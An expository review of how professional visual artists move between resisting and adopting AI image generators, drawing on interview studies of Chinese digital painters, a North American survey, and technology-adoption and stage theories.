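# Whether and how professional visual artists move from resisting generative AI to adopting it and rethinking their practice

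## Image generators, working artists and the claim of three phases

An image generator is a generative AI system that produces pictures from a text prompt, a reference image or both. Well-known examples are Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's GPT Image and Google's Nano Banana. Almost anyone with a computer has been able to use one since the summer of 2022. Professional visual artists (people who earn income from making images, such as illustrators, concept artists and graphic designers) have had to decide how to respond.

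In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed 17 Chinese digital painters, who make two-dimensional pictures with drawing software, from 2021 to 2025. They describe a group that first resisted AI, then adopted it for practical reasons, then rethought what its own work was for. By contrast, in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists, most of them in the United States and Canada, and found that 85% never use generative AI in their work.

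### What the tools do, and where they enter a job

Developers make an image generator by training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers, on a very large collection of captioned pictures. Training adjusts the numbers until the network can turn a description into a matching picture. Stable Diffusion and its relatives start from random visual noise and remove it in small steps, guided by the prompt at each step. The GPT Image models build a picture in sequence, roughly as a chatbot builds a sentence. For most artists, this technical difference matters less than where the training pictures came from, which was often other artists.

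Making reference images is the least intrusive use of a generator. Illustrators collect pictures of poses, costumes and lighting to work from, but the right ones can be hard to find. *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) describes beginners who could not find images to match what they had in mind and pieced several together in Photoshop. A generator can make the missing picture on request. One of the Chinese painters kept generated comic characters on a phone because the colour schemes were appealing.

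Another of the painters used AI for the rough sketch, giving it a general idea and showing the client the draft it produced instead of drawing one. Clients also use AI at this stage. A 3D artist who answered Jiang and colleagues does not use image generators but has had to start from generated pictures that clients sent.

Some artists use AI on the picture itself, for colouring and backgrounds. One painter in China works in four steps: a sketch by hand, colouring by AI, correction by hand, then fine-tuning. A colleague generates background images in a few minutes. Photoshop now has built-in AI functions that extend a picture past its edges or fill a selected area, so avoiding AI takes effort. One graphic designer in the survey avoids updating Photoshop and keeps switching new features off.

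In the fullest use of these tools, the generator makes the whole picture. *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (2026) describes one such session in Midjourney. The designer browses Midjourney's library for an image with the right mood and supplies it as a reference, along with a prompt for a young woman with dark brown hair and a butterfly tattoo on her hand. The designer picks the closest result and uses it as the next reference, then picks the best face and keeps it consistent across new pictures with a feature called Character Reference. In these steps, the designer describes and chooses images but does not draw.

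"Using AI" can mean very different things. Meng and colleagues asked their painters at what stage of a job they used AI and, separately, how much of the output they kept, on a scale from inspiration only, through redrawing and partial use, to adopting the picture directly. A yes-or-no question would count both the painter with the phone full of colour schemes and the Midjourney designer as users, but not the 3D artist who starts from a client's generated picture.

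### The tools changed while researchers were watching

| Date | Release | What was new for an artist |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | OpenAI announces DALL·E | Pictures from a sentence, as a demonstration |
| July 2022 | Midjourney opens its public beta | Anyone can generate pictures, through the chat service Discord |
| August 2022 | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion | A model to download and run at home |
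| March 2023 | Adobe launches Firefly in beta | A generator from the maker of Photoshop |
| September 2023 | Midjourney adds Vary (Region) | Changes to one area while the rest stays put |
| March 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o image generation | Closer obedience to detailed instructions |
| August 2025 | Google releases the first Nano Banana | Editing of existing pictures by plain request |
| April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT Image 2 | A reasoning model takes part in making the picture |
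| July 2026 | Midjourney V8.2 and Flux.3 | New versions of two established generators |
| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT Image 2.5 | A sketch function that turns a drawing into a generated picture |
| November 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT Image 2.6 | Faster output and finer control over rounds of editing |
| December 2026 | Google releases Nano Banana 3 | Layers, and edits to a single object |

The first and last rows differ greatly. The Next Web's *Say hello to OpenAI's DALL-E* (2021) presented the original system as a bot for weird images, with a baby panda in a tutu as the showpiece. Working artists had little to fear or gain from it. In the summer of 2022, Stability AI released "the whole thing", as Willison (2022) put it in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, so anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run Stable Diffusion at home and use it commercially.

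Since then the tools have moved from producing whole pictures towards producing parts that an artist can adjust. With Nano Banana 3, a user can select one object with a tap, a doodle or a few words and change it without altering the rest of the scene. Inquisitr's *Google rolls out Nano Banana 3 image model with object-level editing* (2026) adds that the model splits pictures into layers and is coming to Adobe's software and the Unreal game engine. Google's announcement, *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images* (Alessio and Segaran, 2026), emphasises transparent backgrounds and edits that hold up over many rounds, which matter much more to working illustrators than to casual users. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people now generate 4 billion images a week across the company's products, up from about 700 million in the first week of its March 2025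 launch.

This complicates any account of changing attitudes. Meng and colleagues began in 2021, when most of their painters had at most played with a free app, and finished before any of the 2026 releases. A painter who called the pictures ugly in 2022 and useful in 2024 may have changed their attitude, or may have kept the same standard while the pictures improved. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate these two explanations.

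### Which artists?

Jiang and colleagues point out that research on AI and artistic work often treats "artists" as one general category. *Understanding Generative AI in Art* (2023) is an example. After a pilot with two comics artists, a music producer and an essay writer, Shi, Jain and colleagues interviewed 25 artists from a range of disciplines whose work already involved generative AI. The findings therefore provide little evidence about illustrators in particular or about artists who stayed away from generative AI.

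Commercial illustrators and concept artists (who design the characters and places of a game or film before production starts) work to a client's or employer's brief and deadline, so the client or employer has a say in which tools they use. Among Jiang and colleagues' respondents, pressure to use AI came mostly in formal employment, while the artists whose work discouraged it were mostly freelancers or people who dealt with clients directly. One illustrator had publishing clients who strictly forbade AI and advertising clients who minded it much less.

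Hobbyists have no clients, so they can ignore a new tool for years or experiment with it without risk. Six of Meng and colleagues' 17 painters began the study as hobbyists, so its "digital painters" only partly overlap with the "professional visual artists" in the American survey. Professionals in the Chinese group warmed to AI more than the hobbyists did, so the mix of the two affects the study's overall findings.

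Students are still paying to learn skills that image generators may make less valuable. Meng and colleagues cite a survey of game development by Sikorski, Matulewski and Czerwonka (2025), in which students and specialised artists were particularly negative about generative AI.

Gallery artists sell finished works under their own names, so saving two days on a background is worth little to them if it damages their reputation. They worry about attention going to AI work instead. One artist in Shi and colleagues' pilot complained that some collectors and galleries were chasing the novelty of AI pieces and overlooking skill.

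Other artists train or alter machine learning models, write code, and treat the system itself as their medium. People were making art this way decades before Midjourney. Asking when such an artist stopped resisting makes little sense, and a sample that includes many of them will make the profession look as if it has embraced AI.

### What artists object to

Many artists object first to the lack of consent. Developers trained their models on pictures from the web, mostly without asking the people who made them. In January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt, alleging that the companies had trained on five billion scraped images. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. The objection has also led some artists to stop using certain software. An illustrator in Jiang and colleagues' survey tried Midjourney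 during its beta period but stopped after learning where the training pictures came from. Another gave up Adobe's programs entirely, fearing that clients' work would become training data. Unlike complaints about quality, this objection would remain even if the generators made better pictures.

The second worry is lost commissions. A client who can generate a passable book cover may not pay for one, and a client who still pays may expect it sooner. Shi and colleagues describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, where each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Each artist gains an edge by working faster with AI, whatever the others do. Once they all do it, the edge is gone and they all depend on a tool that many of them dislike.

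That argument assumes that individual artists benefit financially from using AI, but in parts of the market they do not. A scientific illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that art directors blacklist anyone they catch with AI art. Another respondent said that most conventions ban it from their artists' tables, and a comics artist said that many clients came partly because of a no-AI policy. Where buyers punish AI use, refusing to use it is good business as well as a matter of principle. An artist in a game studio and an artist selling prints at conventions could therefore apply the same financial reasoning and reach opposite decisions about AI.

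Authorship is the least clear of the objections. One of the Chinese painters saw art as the human steps of observing, choosing tools, sketching and colouring, which a generator skipped. Another wondered in 2022 what a signature was still worth if viewers could not tell human work from AI work. That year, Jason Allen won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture made in Midjourney. The judges had not known that Midjourney was an AI program, but said afterwards that they would have awarded the prize anyway. Doubt about authorship also affects artists who never use the tools. One artist in the American survey now records the making of most pieces to be able to disprove a false accusation.

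Artists also complain that generated images look alike, which may well happen when thousands of people use the same few models. In 2022 the painters in China blamed this on the images being shallow, but by 2025 some said the images were alike because they were too perfect and showed no trace of being made by hand.

### A phase is not a stage

Meng and colleagues claim that the painters went through three phases. In 2021 and 2022 they moved from curiosity to resistance, rejecting the tools in attitude or in practice. Between 2022 and 2024 they adopted AI pragmatically, because it saved time or because clients and colleagues expected it, whatever they thought of it as art. In 2025 they reached a phase of reflective reconstruction. After using the tools for some time, they redrew the limits of that use and their idea of themselves as artists. Meng and colleagues say that peer influence, from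 colleagues, friends and artist communities, played a large part in these shifts, as did emotion, which ran from playfulness through anger and excitement to fatigue.

Here, a phase is a period in which members of a group respond in a similar way, while a stage is a step that each person must pass through in a fixed order. The two are easy to confuse because a group can go through three distinct phases even when few of its members went through three stages.

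Suppose ten painters all reject AI in the first year. In the second, six adopt it and four still refuse. In the third, three of the six decide to keep AI out of their characters' faces, and the other three carry on as before. As a group, the painters seem to move from resistance to adoption to reflection, but only three of them went through all three phases.

If these are stages, an illustrator who starts work in 2026 and has had image generators since school should still resist them before adopting them. If they are phases, that illustrator may skip resistance, because it belonged to 2022 and to the tools and disputes of that year. Artists also can't move backwards through stages, but several of Jiang and colleagues' respondents tried the tools early on and then gave them up because of poor results or ethical concerns.

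Meng and colleagues use both words, sometimes for the same thing. They describe the painters' path through the middle years as "neither linear nor uniform", which fits "phases" much better, since some of the 17 took up AI out of curiosity and others only because colleagues and clients left them little choice.

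## What theories of technology adoption say about stages

Researchers studied how people adopt new tools long before image generators existed. Some described adoption as a sequence of steps, while others described it as weighing costs and benefits or responding to a threat, with no fixed order. They also differ over refusal, which some theories treat as a way out of the process and others as a position a person can return to at any time.

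### An exit at every step

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (1983) drew the best-known sequence of stages from some 2,300 empirical studies, many of them about farmers. People first learn that something new exists and roughly how it works (knowledge), then form a favourable or unfavourable attitude towards it (persuasion). They choose to adopt or reject it (decision), put it to use (implementation), and afterwards look for reassurance and may change course (confirmation). People move forward as they gather information that reduces their uncertainty about the outcome. Early on they want to know what the thing is, and later what it would do for someone in their position.

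None of Rogers's five steps is resistance, so his theory doesn't require a painter to reject AI before adopting it. He does say that a person may reject an innovation at any step. Rejection is active when someone considers an innovation, and perhaps tries it, before deciding against it, and passive when they never seriously consider it. People who reject an innovation in either way may still adopt it later, after hearing enough in its favour to feel uneasy about having turned it down.

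People can also reject an innovation after adopting it, which Rogers calls discontinuance. They may have found something better, or the innovation may have disappointed them. In one sample of Wisconsin farmers, about as many people dropped an innovation in a given year as took it up for the first time. The artists in Jiang, Taylor and Agnew's survey who gave up image generators because of poor results would count as disappointed. Those who gave them up on ethical grounds fit less well, because Rogers defines disappointment by how well the tool performs.

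The painters' last phase, in which they set limits on their use of AI, resembles what Rogers calls re-invention, where users change an innovation as they adopt it. In a national survey of American schools that adopted new teaching programmes, 56% used only selected parts of them. Similarly, an illustrator might let AI paint the sky but never a face. But re-invention happens while people are putting a tool to use, so an artist could set such limits in the first week, without waiting for a later period of reflection.

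The evidence for the five steps is uneven. Of 148 Iowa farmers who described how they came to use a new weed spray and a new livestock feed, none adopted either one immediately after hearing of it. None skipped the knowledge or decision steps, though a few seemed to have skipped persuasion. But the farmers were recalling past decisions, which people tend to remember as more orderly than they were. Rogers admits that the data are poor for implementation and confirmation, the steps that would include anything like the painters' reflective phase.

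Rogers also describes misjudging a farmer he interviewed for his doctoral research in 1954. The farmer had rejected every agricultural chemical because, he said, they killed earthworms and songbirds. Rogers thought this irrational, and the man ranked as a laggard on his scale. By 1983 the American government had banned several of those chemicals, and Rogers was calling the same farmer a superinnovator in organic farming. Any model that ends in adoption invites this mistake, because it makes an illustrator who refuses AI look like someone who has not adopted it yet, when the refusal may be a settled and sensible decision.

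### Learning from peers and fearing their disapproval

Other people can influence adoption by showing that a tool works, or by penalizing those who are seen using it or refusing it. These two kinds of influence are easy to confuse.

Rogers describes a study of how doctors took up a new antibiotic. Most of the doctors (80%) first heard of it from drug companies, but neither the companies' word nor formal trials persuaded them to prescribe it. They relied on the everyday experience of colleagues. The 19 doctors who started in the first two months tried the drug on an average of only 1.5 patients. Those who started between the fifth and eighth months began with 2.7, since they had other doctors' results to go on. An illustrator learns in the same way from seeing a friend finish a clean background with AI, or from hearing that repairing the generated hands took the friend longer than drawing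 them.

The second kind appears in a Korean village that Rogers studied. A government official gave the married women a lecture on contraception and asked for a show of hands. Eighteen volunteered and went straight to a clinic to have a coil fitted. Rogers attributes this to strong group pressure and concedes that in such cases the decision comes before persuasion. He suggests that his usual order may therefore be tied to particular cultures. Artists who adopt AI for pragmatic reasons can also decide first, since a painter may use it because the studio expects it and be persuaded later or not at all. Such pressure exists outside East Asia too, and the North American artists who felt it were also mostly in formal employment.

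Disapproval can push artists toward AI or away from it. Colleagues in a game studio may look down on someone who insists on painting every rock by hand, while an online community of illustrators may shun a member who admits to using Midjourney. Learning from others changes what a person believes about the tool, so it should affect private work as much as public work. Fear of disapproval should have less effect when nobody can find out what a person does. An illustrator who uses AI on unsigned jobs and denies it online, for example, already knows that the tool works. Experiments can separate the two influences by varying whether anyone will see the choice.

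### A model without steps

Fred Davis published the technology acceptance model in 1989, and it is still the usual starting point for surveys about new software. It has no stages and instead explains use through two beliefs: perceived usefulness, the belief that a system would improve one's performance at work, and perceived ease of use, the belief that using it would take little effort. Ease matters in itself and also because an easier tool seems more useful. The two beliefs shape a person's intention to use the system, which leads to use.

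In this model, a person's use of a technology changes when their beliefs about its usefulness and ease of use change, and it can change back just as easily. If a new version is worse, or an artist's main client bans generated pictures, the artist should find the tool less useful and use it less. The person's history doesn't matter, so a painter who spent two years denouncing AI and one who liked it from the start should behave alike if they now find it equally useful and equally easy to use.

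Many recent tests on AI art tools come from universities. Jiang, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *The psychological mechanism and heterogeneity of art design students' intention to use AI*, surveyed 630 Chinese students (this is not the team that surveyed North American artists). Usefulness, ease, anxiety about AI and confidence in one's own creativity all affected how much work the students wanted to hand over to AI, but indirectly, through their attitudes to AI and to using it. The researchers also note that earlier results conflict. One study found that usefulness predicted design students' intentions, while another found no significant effect among professional designers. But a survey of 392 Chinese designers supported a version of the model.

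In *The competence paradox*, Liu, Meng and Zhang (2026) tested a later model that builds on Davis's by adding social influence and practical support. Among 417 art and design students, those who found image generators more useful had stronger intentions to use them, as the model predicts. But when the researchers controlled for the other factors, students who found the tools easier to use had weaker intentions to use them. Intention also did not significantly predict use. The researchers' explanation is that students treat the tools as a shortcut for coursework, and that the more capable ones are more selective about when to use them.

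Two features of that survey limit what it can show about refusal. Students who said they never used image generators in their coursework did not get the remaining questions about the tools, so the analysis includes no refusers. The questions on social influence covered encouragement from teachers and the influence of classmates and well-known artists who used the tools, but not disapproval. The results therefore cannot show whether any students avoided image generators for fear of being called cheats.

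Students also have no clients to lose, and Liu and colleagues stress that students' professional identities are still forming. They also criticise earlier work on image generators for leaning towards established professionals. For a Finnish master's thesis, *Tekoälykuvageneraattorien omaksuminen visuaalisten taiteilijoiden keskuudessa*, Pasanen (2023) interviewed visual artists, using a version of the acceptance model adapted to art. The artists were impressed by the output and interested in using it for ideas and sketches. But the generators did not fit the way they worked, using them did not feel rewarding, and copyright was a further obstacle. An artist can hold both of Davis's beliefs, that a tool is useful and that it is easy to use, and still not find it rewarding enough to spend the day with. The artists also wanted more control over individual parts of the picture and more room to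 work in rounds. Developers have since added much of that, so interviewing the same artists again would be a good test of whether a lack of usefulness had held them back.

### Threat, control and identity

Other theories start with how a new tool might affect the person using it. *IT-Induced Adaptation and Individual Performance* (Beaudry and Pinsonneault, 2001) draws on the psychology of coping, which studies how people deal with stress. In its model, users faced with a new system assess whether its consequences look good or bad and how much control they have over the situation. Each combination leads to a different strategy.

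| | Much control | Little control |
|---|---|---|
| The system looks like an opportunity | Benefits maximising: reorganise one's work to get the most out of it | Benefits satisficing: take the easy gains and leave it there |
| The system looks like a threat | Disturbance handling: change the work, the tool or one's own skills until the harm shrinks | Self-preservation: limit the distress, for instance by keeping away |

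In this model, a person changes strategy when either assessment changes, in any direction, so the model already accounts for a return to refusal. The first evidence for it was limited to six account managers at two large North American banks. *Opening the Black Box of System Usage* reports a laboratory experiment that combined threat or opportunity with high or low control. The results strongly supported the model, although a laboratory experiment cannot put participants' careers at stake.

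*The Other Side of Acceptance*, a later paper by Beaudry and Pinsonneault, examines how emotions affect the use of new technology. In the study, 249 bank account managers rated how they had felt when their employer announced a new system. Excited managers used the system more because they adapted their work to it. Anxiety kept some managers away, but it led others to ask colleagues for help, which increased their use. Anger averaged only about 1.2 on a scale from one to five, so these managers are a poor guide to artists, some of whom were angry enough to sue.

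Feelings about a technology need not settle, either. In a study at two North American universities, Stein, Newell and colleagues (*Coping with Information Technology*, 2015) found that people with mixed emotions about a system vacillated in how they used it. It would not be unusual, then, for an illustrator to generate reference images one month and stop the next.

Resistance can also harden with time. Lapointe and Rivard (2012), in *Information technology implementers' responses to user resistance*, point out that resistance is useful when it draws attention to real problems with a system. In earlier work, they followed doctors' resistance to new clinical software in three hospitals. At first, each doctor reacted separately to the software's features. When something upset the balance of power between the doctors and another group, the doctors began to resist what the software stood for,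 and then the people promoting it. Their individual reactions also converged into a shared position. An equivalent sequence among artists would move away from adoption, starting with complaints about mangled hands, then objections to what AI means for the profession, then anger at the companies that sell it.

The idea of identity threat comes closest to what the painters in China described in their last phase. Jennifer Petriglieri's *Under Threat* (2011) defines an identity threat as an experience that a person takes as a sign of possible harm to an identity's value or meaning, or to the chance of living it out. People may protect the identity by belittling whoever threatens it, hiding it or arguing for its worth. Or they may restructure it by caring less about it, changing what it means to them or giving it up. Belittling and hiding leave the source of the threat in place, so a person who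 starts that way may have to respond again. This is one reason resistance might come before rethinking, though it doesn't have to.

Nelson and Irwin (2014), in *Defining What We Do—All Over Again*, traced a shift from dismissal to acceptance in librarians' professional writing about internet search. Librarians saw themselves as expert searchers, and by that standard the early search engines looked crude. Their expertise made it harder to notice that ordinary people found the results good enough. Later they redefined their work as connecting people with information, which made search engines compatible with it. The parallel with illustrators is close, but the study describes how an occupation changed its account of itself, so it doesn't show that individual librarians changed in the same way. Some may have welcomed search engines from the beginning, and others may have retired still disliking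 them.

### One illustrator and two predictions

Suppose an illustrator called Lena paints backgrounds for children's books and has refused to use AI since 2022. In late 2026 a friend shows her a tool that can change a single object in a scene without disturbing the rest. A background that would take Lena a day takes the friend half an hour, and it looks good.

Lena now thinks the tool would save time and that she could learn it quickly. Since both beliefs in Davis's model have shifted in the tool's favour, the model predicts that she will try it on her next book unless something else makes it less useful, such as a publisher who forbids AI.

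The coping model predicts a different response. Lena first asks what the tool means for her. Because she sells hand-painted backgrounds, the half-hour demonstration is a threat, and a better result makes it a bigger one. She then asks how much control she has. If her publisher sets the schedule and could cut her fee once it learns how fast a background can be made, she has very little. That puts her in the self-preservation corner of the table, where she is likely to stop following news about AI, spend more time with people who also refuse it and perhaps look for another publisher. If her contract let her choose her own methods and fixed her fee in advance, the model would predict that she experiments on her own terms.

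To find out whether Davis's model or the coping model fits artists better, a researcher would have to ask the same artists about usefulness, threat and control before and after a major AI release, then track what they did. Under Davis's model, artists who now rate the tool as more useful should use it more, however they feel about it. Under the coping model, some of these artists should pull back from using it, mainly those with little control over their work. A single survey would not settle the question because, under either theory, people who already use a tool tend to call it useful.

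### Four tests for a true stage theory

Health psychologists have argued for decades over whether people pass through stages on the way to quitting smoking or taking up exercise. Weinstein, Rothman and Sutton (1998), in *Stage Theories of Health Behavior*, list four requirements for a stage theory: a set of categories, an order for them, similar obstacles to moving on for people in the same category, and different obstacles for people in different categories.

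Sutton, in *Stage Theories of Health Behaviour*, warns against "pseudostages", which a researcher creates by cutting a continuous measure into segments. Rating artists' enthusiasm for AI from one to ten and calling everyone below four a resister would do this. To identify genuine stages, a researcher would need questions that sort artists by their state of mind, such as never having thought about using AI, being undecided, having decided against it or having decided to start. The groups would also have to behave differently. The painters' phases are marked off by calendar years, which cannot be used to sort artists by state of mind.

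Theorists differ on how strictly people must follow the order of the stages. Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock (2008), in *The Precaution Adoption Process Model*, assume that people usually pass through all the stages before they act, but they allow people to move backwards, or to move so quickly that they seem to skip a stage. According to *A review of health behaviour theories*, the psychologist Albert Bandura was stricter and held that true stages cannot be reversed. By his standard, a single artist who adopts AI and later gives it up would count against a stage theory of adoption, whereas the Precaution Adoption Process Model allows for such reversals.

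Painters' resistance is harder to fit into a stage theory than their occasional backsliding. In Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock's model, deciding not to act is a side path that people can skip on their way to action. A stage theory that begins with resistance makes refusal a required step. To support it, data would have to show that nearly all artists who use AI had first rejected it, including those who started work after 2022. Researchers would need to question the same artists repeatedly at short intervals. Sutton recommends short gaps in studies of smoking because longer ones miss movements between stages. Yearly interviews would miss the changes if an artist tried AI in March, dropped it in May and came back to it in October.

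The third requirement, shared obstacles, looks hard for refusal to meet. Some artists refuse over consent, some over quality and some because their clients would leave, so no single change would win over all of them. Refusal can count as one stage only if most refusers name much the same obstacle and removing it would move most of them to the next stage. Otherwise the category needs to be split.

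Experiments can test the fourth requirement. Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock describe a trial with 1,897 homeowners in Columbus, Ohio, a city with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the soil and can cause lung cancer. Some homeowners were undecided about testing their homes, and others had decided to test but had not yet ordered a kit. One video stressed the local danger. Another explained how to test and came with an order form. Among the undecided, 42% of those who saw the danger video moved at least one stage closer to testing, against 19% of those who saw neither video. Among those who had decided to test, the danger video made almost no difference (10% ordered a kit, against 8%), while the how-to video raised orders to 33%. The how-to video did not help only those who had decided, since it also moved 36% of the undecided at least one stage closer to testing.

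Results for smoking, the most common subject for stage theories, have been weaker. Sutton describes an experiment with 92 young smokers who had no plans to quit. Some got help designed for people at that stage, and others got help designed for people who were ready to quit. In the second group, 54% moved forward, compared with 30% of the first, a difference that could have been due to chance. Significantly more people in the second group tried to quit.

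Researchers could test whether the phases are stages by recruiting illustrators who refuse AI because of how developers obtained the training pictures, and others who would like to use it but have not started. They could offer half of each group a generator trained only on licensed and paid-for work, and the other half a free course with a ready-made workflow. If the phases are stages, the licensed generator should lead mainly the refusers to start using AI, and the course mainly those who are already willing. If both offers helped both groups about equally, the artists would differ only in how willing they were, and Davis's two beliefs, about usefulness and ease of use, might describe them better than any list of stages.

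## What the painters said in interviews about work, peers and feelings

Every year from 2021 to 2025, Meng and colleagues gave the painters a survey that asked them to rate AI on scales from 0 to 10. The average score for overall attitude to AI fell in 2022, rose steeply until 2024 and then levelled off. The researchers also interviewed the painters every year to learn the reasons behind the scores. A second paper on the same 17 people, *Where Does the Human End?* (2026), has the same lead authors, longer quotations and more cautious conclusions. It calls the three phases "recurring but non-uniform" and finds the last one in only some of the painters.

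### How the researchers read the interviews

The researchers used thematic analysis, a common method in which a researcher labels passages of interview transcripts with short codes and groups related codes into themes. For example, a remark about scraped pictures might get the code "fear of theft" and end up in a theme about copyright. Two researchers coded the transcripts, but the first author did most of them, so the themes depend heavily on one person's judgement. The team also kept a case file for each painter, with the answers in order of year and gaps for missed interviews. These files are needed to show that an individual painter changed, because the themes only show what many painters were saying in a given year.

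When a survey score moved sharply in a given year, Meng and colleagues went back to that year's interviews to look for the reason. This is a sensible way to explain a score, but they reread the transcripts already knowing that 2022 was the low point, so the interviews are not an independent check on the survey.

The two papers also often word the same painter's remarks from the same year differently, so the quotations need some care. In 2021, P3 (the researchers number the painters P1 to P17) compared image generators to a toy. Meng and colleagues' version includes the words "at that time", as if P3 were looking back from a later year. In the newer version, P3 talks about typing in silly prompts to see what came out. The sense is much the same, but for P14 the difference in wording affects the interpretation.

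### From a toy to an insult

In 2021 image generators amused or disappointed the painters. P5 tried a couple of apps for an afternoon, asked for a warrior and got something "vaguely warrior-shaped" with the wrong proportions. P5 concluded that the software was guessing, an objection that a better program could have met.

A year later, P5 argued instead that a painter who draws a forest has been in one, whereas AI only works out what a forest "statistically looks like". P5 called this retrieval, and drawing warriors with better proportions would not make it creation. Ten of the 15 painters interviewed in 2022 made some version of this argument. P12 said that if patching things together counted as creativity, the bar was "far too low". P4 called some images online "visual gibberish".

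Others were afraid of theft. P7 asked who would own the output if someone trained a model on their work. P2 said that an AI that used their drawings without permission was "stealing my future opportunities".

P8, a game artist at a large company, was neither angry nor afraid, and thought AI was "fine for amateurs" but could not manage the composition, mood and narrative consistency that the studio needed. A painter with a low opinion of AI in 2022 could therefore despise its pictures, fear losing work to them or feel confident that they didn't matter. If people in the same stage must face a shared obstacle, as Weinstein and colleagues argue, the painters' resistance does not look like a single stage.

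The researchers also counted negative descriptions such as "ugly" and "trash", which appeared 155 times in the 2022 interviews and 34 times in 2023, and had almost vanished by 2024. They interviewed 15 painters in 2022 and 15 in 2023 (14 of them in both years), so the average fell from about ten per interview to about two. But the totals don't show how many painters changed their language, and a few vehement people may have supplied most of the 155. "Ugly" is also a judgement on the pictures, which improved a great deal between those two rounds, so the drop may partly reflect better pictures. *Where Does the Human End?* treats the word counts only as "contextual support" for the interviews, and they are too limited to support much more than that.

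### Useful, whatever one thinks of it

By 2023 the painters had begun to admit that AI-generated pictures were good. P11 said that many were hard to tell from human work unless the person posting them admitted to using AI. By 2024 painters were using AI for colour schemes, references, backgrounds and the rough sketches they showed to clients. P2, who had talked about theft two years earlier, now found it "extremely convenient" for backgrounds.

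The painters who used AI in this way still chose among the results themselves, corrected them, maintained a recognisable style and took responsibility for the finished job. P10 adopted AI pragmatically, using it more without coming to like it. P10 still believed that their own drawings looked better than AI's, but AI could finish in a minute what took P10 ten days, so "that doesn't matter".

Those who adopted AI on these terms were mostly professionals. Hobbyists such as P12, P13 and P14 were freer to stay sceptical or use it selectively through 2024.

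The painters' ethical worries lasted after their aesthetic ones faded. As AI entered paid work, they wanted to know who owned a client's picture if AI had made part of it, how to credit such a picture, and whether artists could refuse to have their work scraped. *Where Does the Human End?* describes a shift in emphasis over the five years, from consent in 2022 to credit as mixed workflows spread, and then to pay. A painter could therefore become much more willing to use AI even as their complaints about it increased.

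### Pay, tiredness and the parts a painter keeps

Of the fourteen painters interviewed in 2025, five reported lower pay, fewer openings or unemployment. P2 used to make one concept drawing a week, which counted as fast, and with AI could make three or four a day, or 15 to 20 in a five-day week. The pay was about the same, and P2 said clients asked for more options and more rounds of revision because "you're fast anyway". This fits the prisoner's dilemma that Shi and colleagues described, in which artists lose the advantage of speed once everyone has it. But it is one painter's account, and P2 had also recently moved from a small company to private clients.

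P8's account of falling pay is less direct. In Meng and colleagues' version, P8 says that a boss would naturally stop paying 7,000 yuan for a month's work that AI could do in three minutes. P8 had stopped working professionally by the 2023 interview, so this is not an employee describing their own pay cut, although it sounds like one. In the longer version, P8 explains that they understood the arithmetic only after leaving, and that people still in the industry were getting offers of half the old salary. The halved offers may well be real, but P8 had heard about them from others.

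Six of the 14 painters were tired of AI images. P13 found them "too perfect in a way that feels unsettling", with no trace of handwork. P9 made similar complaints in 2022 and 2025, first indignantly that AI pictures lacked warmth, then wearily that they were everywhere and all looked the same.

P4, a design student, gave the bleakest account. P4 had called AI images gibberish in 2022 but now conceded that AI could handle composition and colour, and almost line quality. "I'm not even angry," P4 said. "I just don't know where I fit." This shift from contempt to despair is hard to describe as a step towards acceptance.

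Other painters had decided which parts of a picture to do themselves. Two planned to use AI only for early ideas so that their work would not undergo "AI-ization". P14 settled on the four-step routine mentioned earlier, in which AI does only the base colours. P6 let AI make backgrounds, colour references and sometimes a rough layout, but never a character's face. P6 said that letting AI design the face would feel like "approving someone else's work instead of drawing".

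P6 and P14 limited their use of AI for different reasons. P6 kept the part that carries a character's personality, while P14 gave AI the colouring because that was "where I always got stuck". A painter who hands over the step they find hardest may be protecting their identity or just getting help. In the newer paper, P14 says the four steps are the only way the drawing still feels like theirs, which supports the idea that they are protecting their identity. In Meng and colleagues' version, P14 says the steps guarantee the drawing's quality and make the work feel meaningful, which could equally describe someone carefully checking a tool's output.

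Including the two who used AI only for early ideas, at least four of the 14 had set a limit of this kind. This shows that reflective reconstruction happens, but four is too few to make it the group's typical outcome in 2025. It also didn't always follow a period of pragmatic adoption. P14, the clearest example, was a hobbyist with no client work and so never had the professionals' commercial reasons for using AI. P2 comes closer to the full sequence, objecting to AI on ethical grounds in 2022, using it for backgrounds in 2024 and having second thoughts in 2025, though these were mostly about money.

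### Group chats

Several painters said the people around them were one reason their attitudes changed. In 2022 this influence was mostly pressure. P10's colleagues kept posting AI drafts in a group chat, and P10 felt out of touch for ignoring them. P3 did not trust the tools but saw everyone nearby testing them and was "worried I'd be left behind".

In 2023, P11 noticed that people who had laughed at AI drawings a year earlier now posted them casually. In 2024, a client asked P6 whether the studio used AI for concept sketches, in a tone that suggested this was already normal, while P6's colleagues were still arguing about it.

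By 2025 four of the 14 painters said their communities had split into people who rejected AI and people who embraced it. Some of P14's friends insisted that real artists must refuse AI, while others posted AI drafts daily, and P14 felt caught between them. P9 muted three or four group chats, saying, "I just wanted to draw my own things." In the mornings people in the chats showed off their latest pictures, and by the afternoon someone was ranting that AI was destroying the industry.

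Peers pushed painters both toward and away from AI, depending partly on which peers a painter listened to. Colleagues and clients mostly made AI seem normal. Friends and online communities were more divided, and their disapproval could make a painter uncomfortable about using AI or about refusing it.

### From curiosity to fatigue

The painters' feelings changed over the same years, from curiosity in 2021 to anger in 2022, when P4 complained that AI was everywhere and "it makes me mad", and P12 took praise for AI's creativity as an insult to years of training. In 2023 P6 was shocked by how good the images had become and sometimes felt inspired. P11 recalled in 2024 being "both scared and thrilled" by the first AI picture that amazed them. By 2025 P13 described the flood of perfect pictures as numbing.

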